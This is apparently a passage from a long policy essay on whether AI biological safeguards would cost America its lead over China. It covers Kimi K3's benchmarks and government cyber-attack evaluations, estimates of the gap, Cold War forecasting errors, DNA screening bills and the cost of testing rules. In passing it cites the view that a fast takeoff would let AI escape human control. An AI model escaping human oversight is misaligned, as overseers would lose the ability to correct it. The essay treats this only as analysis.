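Scott Alexander makes a related case in the Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races*. He argues that electricity made Thomas Edison rich but did not change the balance of power between countries, and every developed country now has it. He says much the same about cars and computers. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. When America built stealth bombers, its enemies had planes that were slightly less stealthy. Alexander compares AI to the bombers, since a country two years behind still has AI, though somewhat worse.

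He makes an exception for a fast takeoff, in which AI improves itself so quickly that a country six months behind soon finds its rival thousands of years ahead. But everyone he knows who expects this also expects the AI to escape human control, because nobody would have time to correct its faults between one version and the next. He therefore accuses many people who talk about the race of inconsistency, because they treat AI as an ordinary technology when they dismiss its dangers but not when they reject any delay.

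That is a fair complaint about some advocates, and there is a similar inconsistency in the dispute over pandemics. If AI will be powerful enough for one country to conquer the rest, it will probably also be powerful enough to help a small group make a pathogen. Someone who thinks the biological danger is exaggerated because chatbots are not that clever has less reason to expect that later models will let one country dominate the world.

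Alexander's examples, electricity and cars, are weaker than his logic. Both spread within decades, but Horowitz's example, the Industrial Revolution, is harder to dismiss. Countries that industrialised early went on to conquer much of the world without any single decisive invention. But their leads lasted for generations, and nobody has a lead like that in AI.

Alexander also wrote before GPT-5 was released, and he doubted a fast takeoff because computing power often limits research. There is less reason for that doubt now. In a LessWrong post on 1 December, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) wrote that recent evidence suggests powerful AI may arrive sooner than people had thought.

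His least persuasive argument is that it would hardly matter who won. He thinks Xi Jinping imprisoned the Uyghurs because he feared revolt, and that a ruler with unlimited power would have nothing to fear and more than enough wealth to share. He may be right, but people would then depend entirely on one man's goodwill, and losing the power to remove a ruler is much of the harm at issue in the leadership argument.

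Rohit Krishnan's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, in Strange Loop Canon, criticises a different essay by Alexander, about whether safety rules would help China. Krishnan asks how bad losing would be in two scenarios. If AI is useful but mundane, "losing means we're Europe", which he considers unpleasant but "not that bad". If AI becomes something like a god, "losing is forever".

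Krishnan's distinction is the most useful in this part of the dispute because falling behind is an ordinary loss in the mundane world but a catastrophe in one where AI improves itself without human help. How much the catastrophe should count depends on how likely that second world is, and Krishnan does not put much weight on it.

### What Kimi K3 could and couldn't do

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by the 27th. The company's own description, *Kimi K3*, says the model has 2.8 trillion parameters. Arena users ranked it above every American model at front-end coding, which is building the parts of a website that visitors see. It also ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's general ranking and cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to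 the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, reports that only two American models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored higher on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index. It also found Kimi K3 at the frontier in writing fast code for AI chips, which matters more than web design if AI is going to speed up AI research.

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute think tank concluded that China had caught up, while the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks.

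Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got a very different answer when they instead tested how well Kimi K3 could attack computer systems. They published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One test gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser and asked them to build working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which is running any code the attacker chooses on the target machine. The best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

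The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest American models finished it six and seven times.

The testers call their results preliminary. Kimi K3's overall cyber score rests on the browser test alone, and the simulated network had nobody defending it. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results compare what the models can do rather than what the public can use. Above all, the tests cover only cyberattacks. Kimi K3 might be much closer to the frontier in chemistry or persuasion, or further from it.

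A model can be nearly level on an average of many tests and still be far behind on the hardest tasks. If a lead in AI ever becomes decisive, it will probably be through hard tasks such as breaking into a defended military network, so a user poll about web pages is weak evidence about such a lead.

### Counting the months

Analysts often measure the gap between American and Chinese AI in months, by finding the earliest American model that a Chinese model matches and counting the time between the two releases. The research group Epoch AI compares models using an index that combines many benchmarks, and CAISI uses its own set of tests. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only cyberattacks, and the blogger thezvi gives a personal judgement in *On Kimi K3*.

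| Source | Comparison | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023, before Kimi K3 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
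| thezvi | Kimi K3, overall | At least 4 months, with 6 the best guess |

The size of the gap depends on the test. CAISI put DeepSeek's model eight months behind in general ability, but on short cyber tasks UK AISI found it level with a model released five months earlier. On the long simulated attack, it did worse than an American model released seven months earlier. UK AISI estimated the gap at 6 to 10 months in 2025 and has since lowered its estimate. The new estimate may still slightly understate the open models' abilities because the testers did not tune them for best performance.

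A gap measured in months also doesn't show how much models improved in that time. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched American models from February on the short tasks. But in April two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen. A four-month gap that includes such a jump is a much larger difference in ability than four months in a quiet year. thezvi makes the same point about Kimi K3, writing that the months are "denser now". UK AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will make the same jump. CAISI also compares only released models, so the count leaves out stronger models that a laboratory keeps to itself, although a government in a real contest would want to use them.

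Others measure the gap as a percentage of test scores. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the best Chinese models trailed by 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%. The gap appears to be shrinking steadily toward zero, but if the remaining 3% consists of the hardest questions, closing it may take longer than closing the previous 10%.

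The history on Epoch AI's index is less steady. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a paper by the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), gives approximate gaps read from a chart. America led by about 26 points in September 2023, by only 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 appeared, and by about 9 in November 2025. In the later comparison, Claude Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 5 points, 163 to 158. People also said in January 2025 that China had caught up, before the gap widened again.

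### Chips and borrowed answers

Computing power is America's clearest advantage. Hedlin's figure of 75% of the world's capacity would give the United States at least three times as much as China, since every other country shares the remaining quarter. Krishnan, summarising Alexander, gives a ratio of about ten to one, which could range from 1.7 to one to 30 to one depending on American export controls. The size of the advantage is therefore uncertain, and may depend most on how many chips Washington lets China buy.

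A count of chips inside China would miss the ones Chinese companies rent elsewhere. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences meant to limit their access to large amounts of computing power in foreign data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power, according to people familiar with the companies cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The same people said Z.AI planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but the new rule could delay it until 2027. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind. So the gap may be widening again, as it did after DeepSeek-R1.

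A count of chips also doesn't measure how well companies use them. Z.AI says its new 750-billion-parameter model, GLM-5.4, performs as well as models three or four times its size. Chinese laboratories have also saved computing power by distillation, training their models on the answers of better ones. Anthropic says four Chinese companies had at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude, using about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. SCSP notes that nobody has independently verified these figures, and that benchmark scores cannot show how much of China's progress comes from distillation and how much from its own engineering.

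How much of China's progress comes from copying American models matters more than the current gap in months. If most of it does, China can come close to the American level but will struggle to pull far ahead, and better protection against copying would widen the gap. If Chinese laboratories got here mostly through their own skill, they could take the lead. tilmanr and Schaeffer separate these two sources of ability because they want to know what would happen if American companies slowed down, which a later section discusses.

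### How likely is a catastrophic loss?

No expert panel seems to have estimated the risk of subjection to China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign values to the outcomes of a race, but only to rank them, and they give no probabilities. Krishnan came closest to a calculation. He listed five uncertainties, such as how fast AI will improve and how soon China could catch up, gave each four possible settings, and asked Claude to choose sensible probabilities and simulate the 1,024 combinations. He does not claim the result is accurate.

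Anyone who wants a number has to multiply at least four probabilities. The figures below are invented, and cover the next ten years.

| Question | Sceptic | Middle | Alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI become powerful enough for a large lead to bring world domination? | 5% | 30% | 60% |
| If so, will any country get a large enough lead? | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| If so, will that country be China? | 10% | 20% | 40% |
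| If so, will China use it to dominate, and succeed? | 30% | 50% | 80% |
| **Chance of subjection to China** | **0.015%** | **0.6%** | **7.7%** |

None of the individual answers is absurd, but the results differ by a factor of about 500. The lower and upper quarters of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel on epidemics differed by a factor of 200.

Kimi K3 makes it more likely that China will be the leader if anyone gets far ahead, but a close race is also evidence that nobody is getting far ahead. A three-month lead would not give a country the power to rule the others. China could have the world's best model next year without the danger of subjection rising much, unless AI research had already begun to accelerate sharply. The first question in the table therefore matters most, and none of the measures of the current gap helps answer it.

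I think the evidence favours a probability below 1% over one near 8%. China's laboratories still depend heavily on foreign chips, no Chinese model has clearly led overall, and every large lead so far has shrunk. But this evidence comes from a period when people did most of the research, so it is a poor guide to one when AI does it. Even 0.6% is too large to dismiss, because multiplied by a loss as large as that of the 150-trillion-dollar pandemic, it comes to 900 billion dollars. However, only the probability that a safeguard adds to that 0.6% should count against it.

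## How have earlier warnings of both kinds turned out?

Nobody can yet check the estimates of an AI-assisted epidemic or of Chinese domination. But decades ago Americans heard similar warnings about the Soviet Union and terrorists, and enough records are now public to compare many of those warnings with what happened.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to America. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many American politicians and officers concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States, and this expected shortfall became known as the missile gap. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a documentary history from the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), compares the number of launchers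 that American intelligence forecast in early 1960 with the number the Soviet Union turned out to have.

| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140 to 200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250 to 350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350 to 450 | 640 |

The joint forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. Analysts assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy large numbers of the rocket it was testing, but Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few of these cumbersome missiles and wait for a better design. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting in February 1959 that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. A CIA paper that June accepted the boast as fact.

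There were signs that he was bluffing. A panel of outside experts had expected 30 to 40 Soviet test flights by July 1959, but counted only 25 when it met in August. A CIA analyst estimated that a large missile force would need up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody could find them. In the spring of 1960 a working group checked about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the already known test range. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the evidence.

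The Air Force's argument was hard to refute, because American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. Satellites settled the question. The first successful flight, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. In September 1961 the agencies reported a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which is among the State Department's historical documents. The Air Force dissented and put the number at about 50.

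By then the United States had spent four years reacting to a gap that didn't exist. It had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, and Bird and Bird think it was probably ahead in ICBMs as early as 1959. The warning was premature rather than baseless, because the force that analysts had expected by 1961 arrived about three years late. A later estimate in the State Department collection gives 205 to 235 Soviet launchers for mid-1964. Forecasts became much more accurate once analysts had satellite photographs. In September 1961 they predicted 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the actual number was 91.

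### The bomb that came early

A decade earlier, American analysts had made the opposite mistake. In July 1948 they judged that the Soviet Union would most probably complete its first atomic bomb in mid-1953 and that the earliest "remotely possible" date was mid-1950, according to Atomic Archive's text of *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. A CIA study of the failure found that the agency last circulated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union exploded its first bomb.

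The analysts had learned that in the summer of 1947 the Soviet leadership was seriously worried about the project's lack of progress. This may have encouraged the analysts to expect a late date, but a dictatorship worried about delays can also assign more scientists and money to the work.

A separate decision limited the damage. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission wanted the United States to be able to detect nuclear tests, to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor". Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* describes an interim detection network that was running routinely by spring 1949. The network allowed President Truman's government to break the news of the Soviet test on 23 September, which shocked Moscow, according to History News Network. Unlike the forecast, the network would have been useful whenever the Soviet bomb came.

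The test also ended a four-year American monopoly on nuclear weapons. The monopoly was perhaps the closest any country has come to the decisive strategic advantage that people fear from AI, yet the United States did not use it to subdue the Soviet Union or even to stop it from building a bomb. The early American arsenal was small, and another government might have been more ruthless, so the case is only modest evidence that a large lead in AI would be safe.

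### Aum Shinrikyo and the forecast for 2013

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic sect, ran the most extensive biological weapons programme of any known private group. In 1990 its members sprayed what they hoped was a deadly toxin from trucks near American bases and Japan's parliament, and in 1993 they released anthrax over a neighbourhood. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, nobody noticed the first attacks, and the later one killed some pets and birds but injured no people. The sect did more harm with a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin, which it released in the Tokyo underground in March 1995, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500 (Zanders 2016, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*).

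Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a long study of the sect, explained the difference in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). A trained person can make a chemical weapon by following a recipe, he said, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". This fits the 2025 laboratory trial, in which most beginners failed with or without AI. But the sect had its own biological specialist, so it was closer to people with some training, a group no trial has yet tested. Aum's case also weakens the sceptics' argument that hardly anyone wants to commit indiscriminate mass murder. Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, concludes that repeated failure did not dissuade the sect.

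Several prominent Americans later predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with such weapons within five or ten years, according to the University of Maryland's *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). It singles out the political scientist Graham Allison, who also sat on the WMD Commission, which Congress set up to study weapons of mass destruction. In December 2008 the commission's *World at Risk* (2008) warned that, unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency", terrorists would more likely than not use such a weapon somewhere by the end of 2013. The WMD Commission (2010) repeated the forecast and said a biological weapon was more likely than a nuclear one.

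The commissioners had spent six months on the question and interviewed more than 250 people, according to Government Technology. But they never explained how the interviews led them to "more likely than not", as the Cato Institute's *Predicting Alarmism* complained within days. The Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* reported that the forecast drew more attention than the commission's 15 recommendations.

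The deadline passed without a biological or nuclear attack that killed large numbers of people. The commission's defenders can say that governments acted in time, and the word "unless" in its warning makes that impossible to disprove. Still, a better than even chance over five years implies a chance of about 13% a year. If that rate had applied to mass-casualty attacks and stayed constant, the chance of reaching the end of 2026 without one would have been about 8%.

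### What a quiet record can show

The same quiet years say much less about the smaller risks in today's estimates. GovAI's analysis put the yearly chance of a lone attacker starting an epidemic at 0.15% without AI and 1.0% with it. The chance of thirty years without such an epidemic is

0.9985³⁰ = 96% at the lower rate

0.99³⁰ = 74% at the higher rate

After thirty quiet years, someone who first thought the two rates equally likely should put only 56% on the lower rate and 44% on the higher one.

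Even this overstates what the record can show about AI. Models have matched expert virologists on a troubleshooting test only since April 2025, so for most of those thirty years no attacker had such help. If models raised the risk to 1% a year that month, there would still be a 98% chance of two years without an epidemic. People who say that terrorists have never managed it are probably right that the old risk was low, but the biological argument is that the risk has changed.

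### Nixon gives up biological weapons

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, a decision that raised both fears. The United States had spent 25 years developing the weapons, and the programme had just reached fruition. Over the next three years the country destroyed its stockpile but continued defensive research, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. Critics could reasonably worry that the Soviet Union would pull ahead.

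Leitenberg's 2014 testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, describes how the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the final text of the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons. The British draft had also banned research and provided for inspections, but the two superpowers deleted both provisions. Countries signed the convention in April 1972, a few months after the Soviet leadership had secretly approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme.

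The Soviet biological weapons programme grew to 40 to 50 facilities, many disguised as civilian institutes. Several plants were ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Western governments suspected violations, especially after a 1979 accident released anthrax over part of Sverdlovsk, but they learned much more when the director of a Soviet institute defected in October 1989.

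### The Soviet leadership argument

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reconstructs the decision mostly from interviews and memoirs, because the Soviet records are still secret. The old programme was stagnating in the late 1960s, and one of its scientists later said that the military had considered closing it. Soviet genetics was also far behind the West's because the state had enforced the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's false theories for decades.

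Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership, wanted money to catch up. Zilinskas thinks he got it by arguing that the Pentagon would probably use genetic engineering to make weapons. In a quotation that may be apocryphal, Ovchinnikov said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing weapons programme and wanted to save it, became his ally. Soviet military intelligence habitually exaggerated American strength, and very few officials had the clearance to question such claims about biology.

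This was a Soviet version of the leadership argument, but the United States, the rival it warned about, had just given up its own biological weapons programme. Soviet generals did have reason to worry about missiles, in which the United States was ahead around 1970, and Zilinskas lists the military balance among the reasons for the new programme. He does not trace the American lead to the false alarm of 1957, but the weapons programmes that the United States rushed into after Sputnik probably contributed to that lead.

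Americans also encouraged the Soviet mistake directly. After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. Other parts of the government did not know about the deception, which officials ended in mid-1971. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their joint history, thought it might have led to the massive expansion of Soviet anthrax production. Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that it had not influenced the decision to violate the convention. Both could be true, because the deception could have increased anthrax production without affecting the decision to cheat. Either way, it undermined the message that Nixon's renunciation was meant to send.

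### Was American restraint a mistake?

For about twenty years the Soviet Union had biological weapons, which the United States had given up. Zilinskas thinks NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for an attack with them. But Leitenberg found that the delivery systems could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, so they mainly threatened Europe and China. America's nuclear weapons could still deter an attack, and the Soviet Union never fought the war it had prepared for. In hindsight the United States suffered little harm from giving up these weapons, although a war in Europe could have made the harm enormous.

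Restraint also had benefits. Almost every line of research in the new Soviet programme followed one visible in the American programme before 1969, and Soviet engineers apparently copied weapon designs that the Pentagon had carelessly published. If the American programme had continued, it would probably have given them more to copy, and it would have given Ovchinnikov a true argument in place of his false one.

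Because the Soviet programme broke the convention, Western leaders had grounds to object to it. Between May 1990 and July 1991 they pressed the Soviet government to end the programme as many as fifteen times. President Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed, but in 1992 American pressure forced his successor, Boris Yeltsin, to admit it. But Russia never fully opened its military laboratories, and Leitenberg said in 2014 that outsiders could not tell whether the work there had ended.

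The Soviet government did not follow Nixon's example. American restraint did little to reassure the Soviets, who either could not verify it or did not want to. When the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons facilities in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet security officers told their own scientists that the Americans were still cheating.

The best argument against Nixon's decision is that giving up its weapons first left the United States with little to trade for inspections. Slides from a University of Maryland (2013) presentation on the joint history suggest that inspections might have mattered. By November 1986 Soviet leaders were planning to destroy their biological stockpile because they expected a separate treaty on chemical weapons to bring foreign inspectors. The Soviet military delayed the destruction for years and continued its advanced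 research, but the prospect of inspectors had more effect than Nixon's example.

In 1972, though, the Soviet Union might have refused any treaty with inspections, and keeping American biological weapons would have added little to nuclear deterrence. The Soviet cheating shows that the convention needed verification, but it does not show that the United States would have been safer if it had kept the weapons.

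Nixon gave up biological weapons, which his government considered of little military use, whereas advanced AI models are valuable to businesses, scientists and soldiers. His decision is therefore better evidence about narrow biological safeguards than about a general slowdown in AI development.

### Interested experts and secret evidence

Both kinds of warning have sometimes overstated the danger and sometimes understated it. American analysts overestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build and how long it would take to build an atomic bomb. The commission of 2008 expected terrorists to succeed sooner than they did, while Western governments were slow to discover the full scale of the largest biological weapons programme in history. This record is a reason to treat current estimates of both dangers as more uncertain, but not to raise or lower them all.

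The errors about missiles followed the forecasters' interests. In 1960 the Air Force, which stood to gain most from an American missile build-up, predicted about 200 Soviet launchers for mid-1961. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, predicted about 50, and the CIA's figure was in between. But even the lowest forecast was about twelve times too high, so self-interest explained only part of the error. Soviet secrecy left every agency guessing, and their estimates improved only when satellites let them count launchers.

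Secrecy also misled governments about their own activities. Soviet military officials habitually lied to Gorbachev about the biological programme, and the officials who ran the American deception had not told the White House about it.

Outsiders can test any AI model that a company publishes, so governments and critics could check how close Kimi K3 came to the American frontier. They cannot count the stronger models that laboratories keep private, or the people who use a downloaded model to learn about pathogens. Errors as large as those of the 1950s are most likely in estimates of these two numbers, and so far most of the evidence on both comes from the companies that build the models.

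## How much lead would biological safeguards cost?

Outsiders cannot see the models that laboratories keep private, but they can estimate how long a particular safeguard would delay their development. The leadership argument against a safeguard depends largely on that delay. Delaying American developers by two days would hardly change the chance of Chinese dominance, however terrible dominance would be, but delaying them by six months could use up the whole lead.

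### Screening DNA orders

The safeguards that would reduce the US lead in AI the least place no requirements on AI developers. In January 2026, senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would require DNA screening. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year to write rules for companies that sell synthetic DNA, or machines that make it, to American customers. Sellers would have to check orders against a list of dangerous sequences, verify who the customer is, and share enough information to catch someone who splits a dangerous sequence among several suppliers. Auditors would test sellers at random intervals by trying to get past their checks, and a company that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000.

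Cotton and Klobuchar tried to keep their bill's burden on DNA companies and customers small. Universities with a good record could get faster reviews, and companies would not have to check customers who order clearly harmless products. Many leading American biotechnology firms already meet the bill's standards, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026). The senators begin the bill by warning that the United States risks losing its biotechnology lead to foreign adversaries, so they evidently think screening DNA orders is compatible with keeping that lead.

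The leadership argument therefore fails as an objection to screening. A better objection is that screening may not work well enough. The bill would require officials to update the rules only every two years, while the models that might help someone evade them improve every few months. But it also includes a fast procedure for adding new sequences to the list, which would partly make up for the slow updates.

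In June 2026, an open letter organised by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and the Institute for Progress asked Congress for the same thing. Amodei signed it, as did Dean Ball, who helped draft the Action Plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Meta's chief AI officer and Y Combinator's founder also signed, although all three organisations had campaigned against California's SB 1047 two years earlier.

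The two camps could agree because the letter avoids what divides them. The signatories write that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". More than twenty years ago, scientists published methods for rebuilding viruses from strands of DNA, so someone who thinks chatbots add nothing to the danger can still want DNA sellers to check customers' orders. Screening also works the same way whether the customer got help from an American model, a Chinese one or a textbook.

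Commercial interests also favored a screening law. The heads of two DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, signed too. A company that screens voluntarily pays for it while a careless rival does not, and a law requiring screening would end that disadvantage. The signatories also asked for one national standard instead of a patchwork of state laws, and AI companies want the same in their own field.

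Josh Wentzel of FAI called the proposal "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*. Sacks didn't sign the letter and nobody signed for a16z, but that doesn't show they opposed the proposal, since the Action Plan already backed a narrower screening rule. Even with so little opposition, the bill was moving slowly through Congress when the letter appeared.

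Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) lists other measures that would not delay any model, including monitoring for unfamiliar pathogens, stockpiles of reusable respirators for essential workers, and medicines that work against many viruses. These measures cost public money, but the leadership argument is no reason to oppose them.

### Testing and disclosure

Measures such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest AI companies to publish a safety policy, test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon or attack infrastructure, and report dangerous results to the government.

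In late 2025, Scott Alexander estimated the cost of AI safety measures in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He put the yearly budgets of two non-profit testing groups, METR and Apollo Research, at $5 million and $15 million, and assumed that OpenAI would need $25 million to do the same work itself. He guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add 0.1% or less. People who work at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, which he expected campaigners to ask for next.

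Alexander put America's computing power at ten times China's. If safety rules make training 2% more expensive, the largest American model can be about 9.8 times the size of the largest Chinese one (10 ÷ 1.02). He concluded that the effect on the race is too small to matter.

These are informal guesses, and the percentage depends heavily on the company's size. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. It would cost Sacks's two founders in a garage nothing. For a company just over the $1 billion threshold, $25 million of testing would be about 2.5% of the research budget, and for OpenAI the share would be much smaller.

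Under the framework, a covered company would publish a report on each new model that is materially more capable, a wider risk report every six months, and an account of how it manages these risks. It would report serious incidents to the government within 15 days. It would also hire an independent evaluator to review its latest risk report, but this review need not delay a release.

Six companies have since promised to do some of this without a law. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Companies monitor their models for dangers, including biological and chemical ones, an internal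 team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone. On 3 December the White House said the companies would have internal teams and outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei considered it only "a start" while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". But the accord weakens the leadership argument against testing. If American companies are going to pay for monitoring and auditors anyway, a law requiring the same things adds little further delay. The law's extra burden would come from publishing the results and from penalties for companies that break their word.

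### From a percentage to days

A percentage of training costs can be converted into months of lead using the rate at which training algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that they become about six times as efficient each year, so a developer needs about a sixth of the computing power to reach the same level of ability a year later.

Suppose safety work takes 1% of a developer's computing power. The developer has made up the loss once its algorithms are 1% more efficient. After d days they are 6^(d/365) times as efficient, so the delay is the value of d for which

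6^(d/365) = 1.01

This gives about 2 days. The table repeats the calculation for larger costs and for an older estimate of a threefold yearly improvement, cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

| Cost of the rule | Delay if efficiency rises sixfold a year | Delay if it rises threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of computing power | 2 days | 3 days |
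| 2% | 4 days | 7 days |
| 10% | 19 days | 32 days |
| 20% | 37 days | 61 days |
| Three-month review that stops all work | 90 days | 90 days |

A permanent overhead causes a fixed delay that doesn't grow each year. A developer that always spends 10% on safety stays 19 days behind where it would have been. If the American lead is six months, a 1% overhead uses up about a hundredth of it, a 10% overhead about a tenth, and a three-month halt uses up half.

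The conversion probably overstates the delay from lost computing power, because companies also buy more chips. If a developer also doubles its computing power each year, a 10% overhead delays it by 14 days instead of 19. But the conversion leaves out the time of the people who do the safety work and of those who wait for them.

### Krishnan's reply

Rohit Krishnan's reply to Alexander in Strange Loop Canon is about that missing time. He agrees with most of Alexander's points but rejects the conclusion. He argues that a 1% overhead is harmless only if a company can keep testing separate from its other work, and that no organisation works like that. Researchers wait for approvals, lawyers ask questions, and everyone tries fewer things in a month.

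His example is Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees work in the legal department. Krishnan thinks they slow the company down by much more than their 2.5% share of the staff. He also suspects that the brilliant 22-year-olds whom AI laboratories want to hire would avoid a company full of compliance work. He expects rules to grow, as American financial regulation did after 2008 and aviation security after September 2001.

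Krishnan is probably right that friction costs more than the testing itself. Alexander's informants said much the same, and he had already raised his estimate tenfold to account for it. But Krishnan doesn't say how many times more friction costs. If it raised Alexander's estimate another tenfold, from 2% to 20% of the cost of training, the delay would be 37 days, or a fifth of a six-month lead. To use up the whole six months, the rules would have to add about 145% to the cost of training. It is hard to believe that publishing reports and paying evaluators could add that much.

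Krishnan's claim about talent is weaker. A commenter on the essay replied that the strong researchers he knows generally want to build advanced AI with some care, and that many of them have moved to Anthropic, the company most associated with safety. This evidence is anecdotal, but Krishnan offers none for his claim.

Krishnan and Alexander draw opposite lessons from the growth of regulation after a disaster. Krishnan wants to avoid creating a regulatory system that will expand. Alexander thinks governments overreact after a catastrophe, so a modest rule that makes one less likely also makes a harsh rule less likely. If terrorists used a chatbot to make even a few people ill, he expects the AI industry would face the kind of regulation airlines faced after September 2001. Neither argument can be checked in advance, but Krishnan's assumes that legislators will add to rules that have not failed,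 while Alexander's assumes only that they will react to a disaster, as they usually do.

The two agree that some AI rules threaten the lead. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would require any institution that uses AI to make decisions about people, such as a school or a hospital, to assess it every year for discrimination. Alexander thinks such rules do more damage than requiring tests of the largest models, because they discourage thousands of small organisations from using AI, and China hopes to win by using AI more widely. This part of the leadership argument hardly applies to biological safeguards, which place almost no burden on ordinary users.

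### Chips, and what Kimi K3 changes

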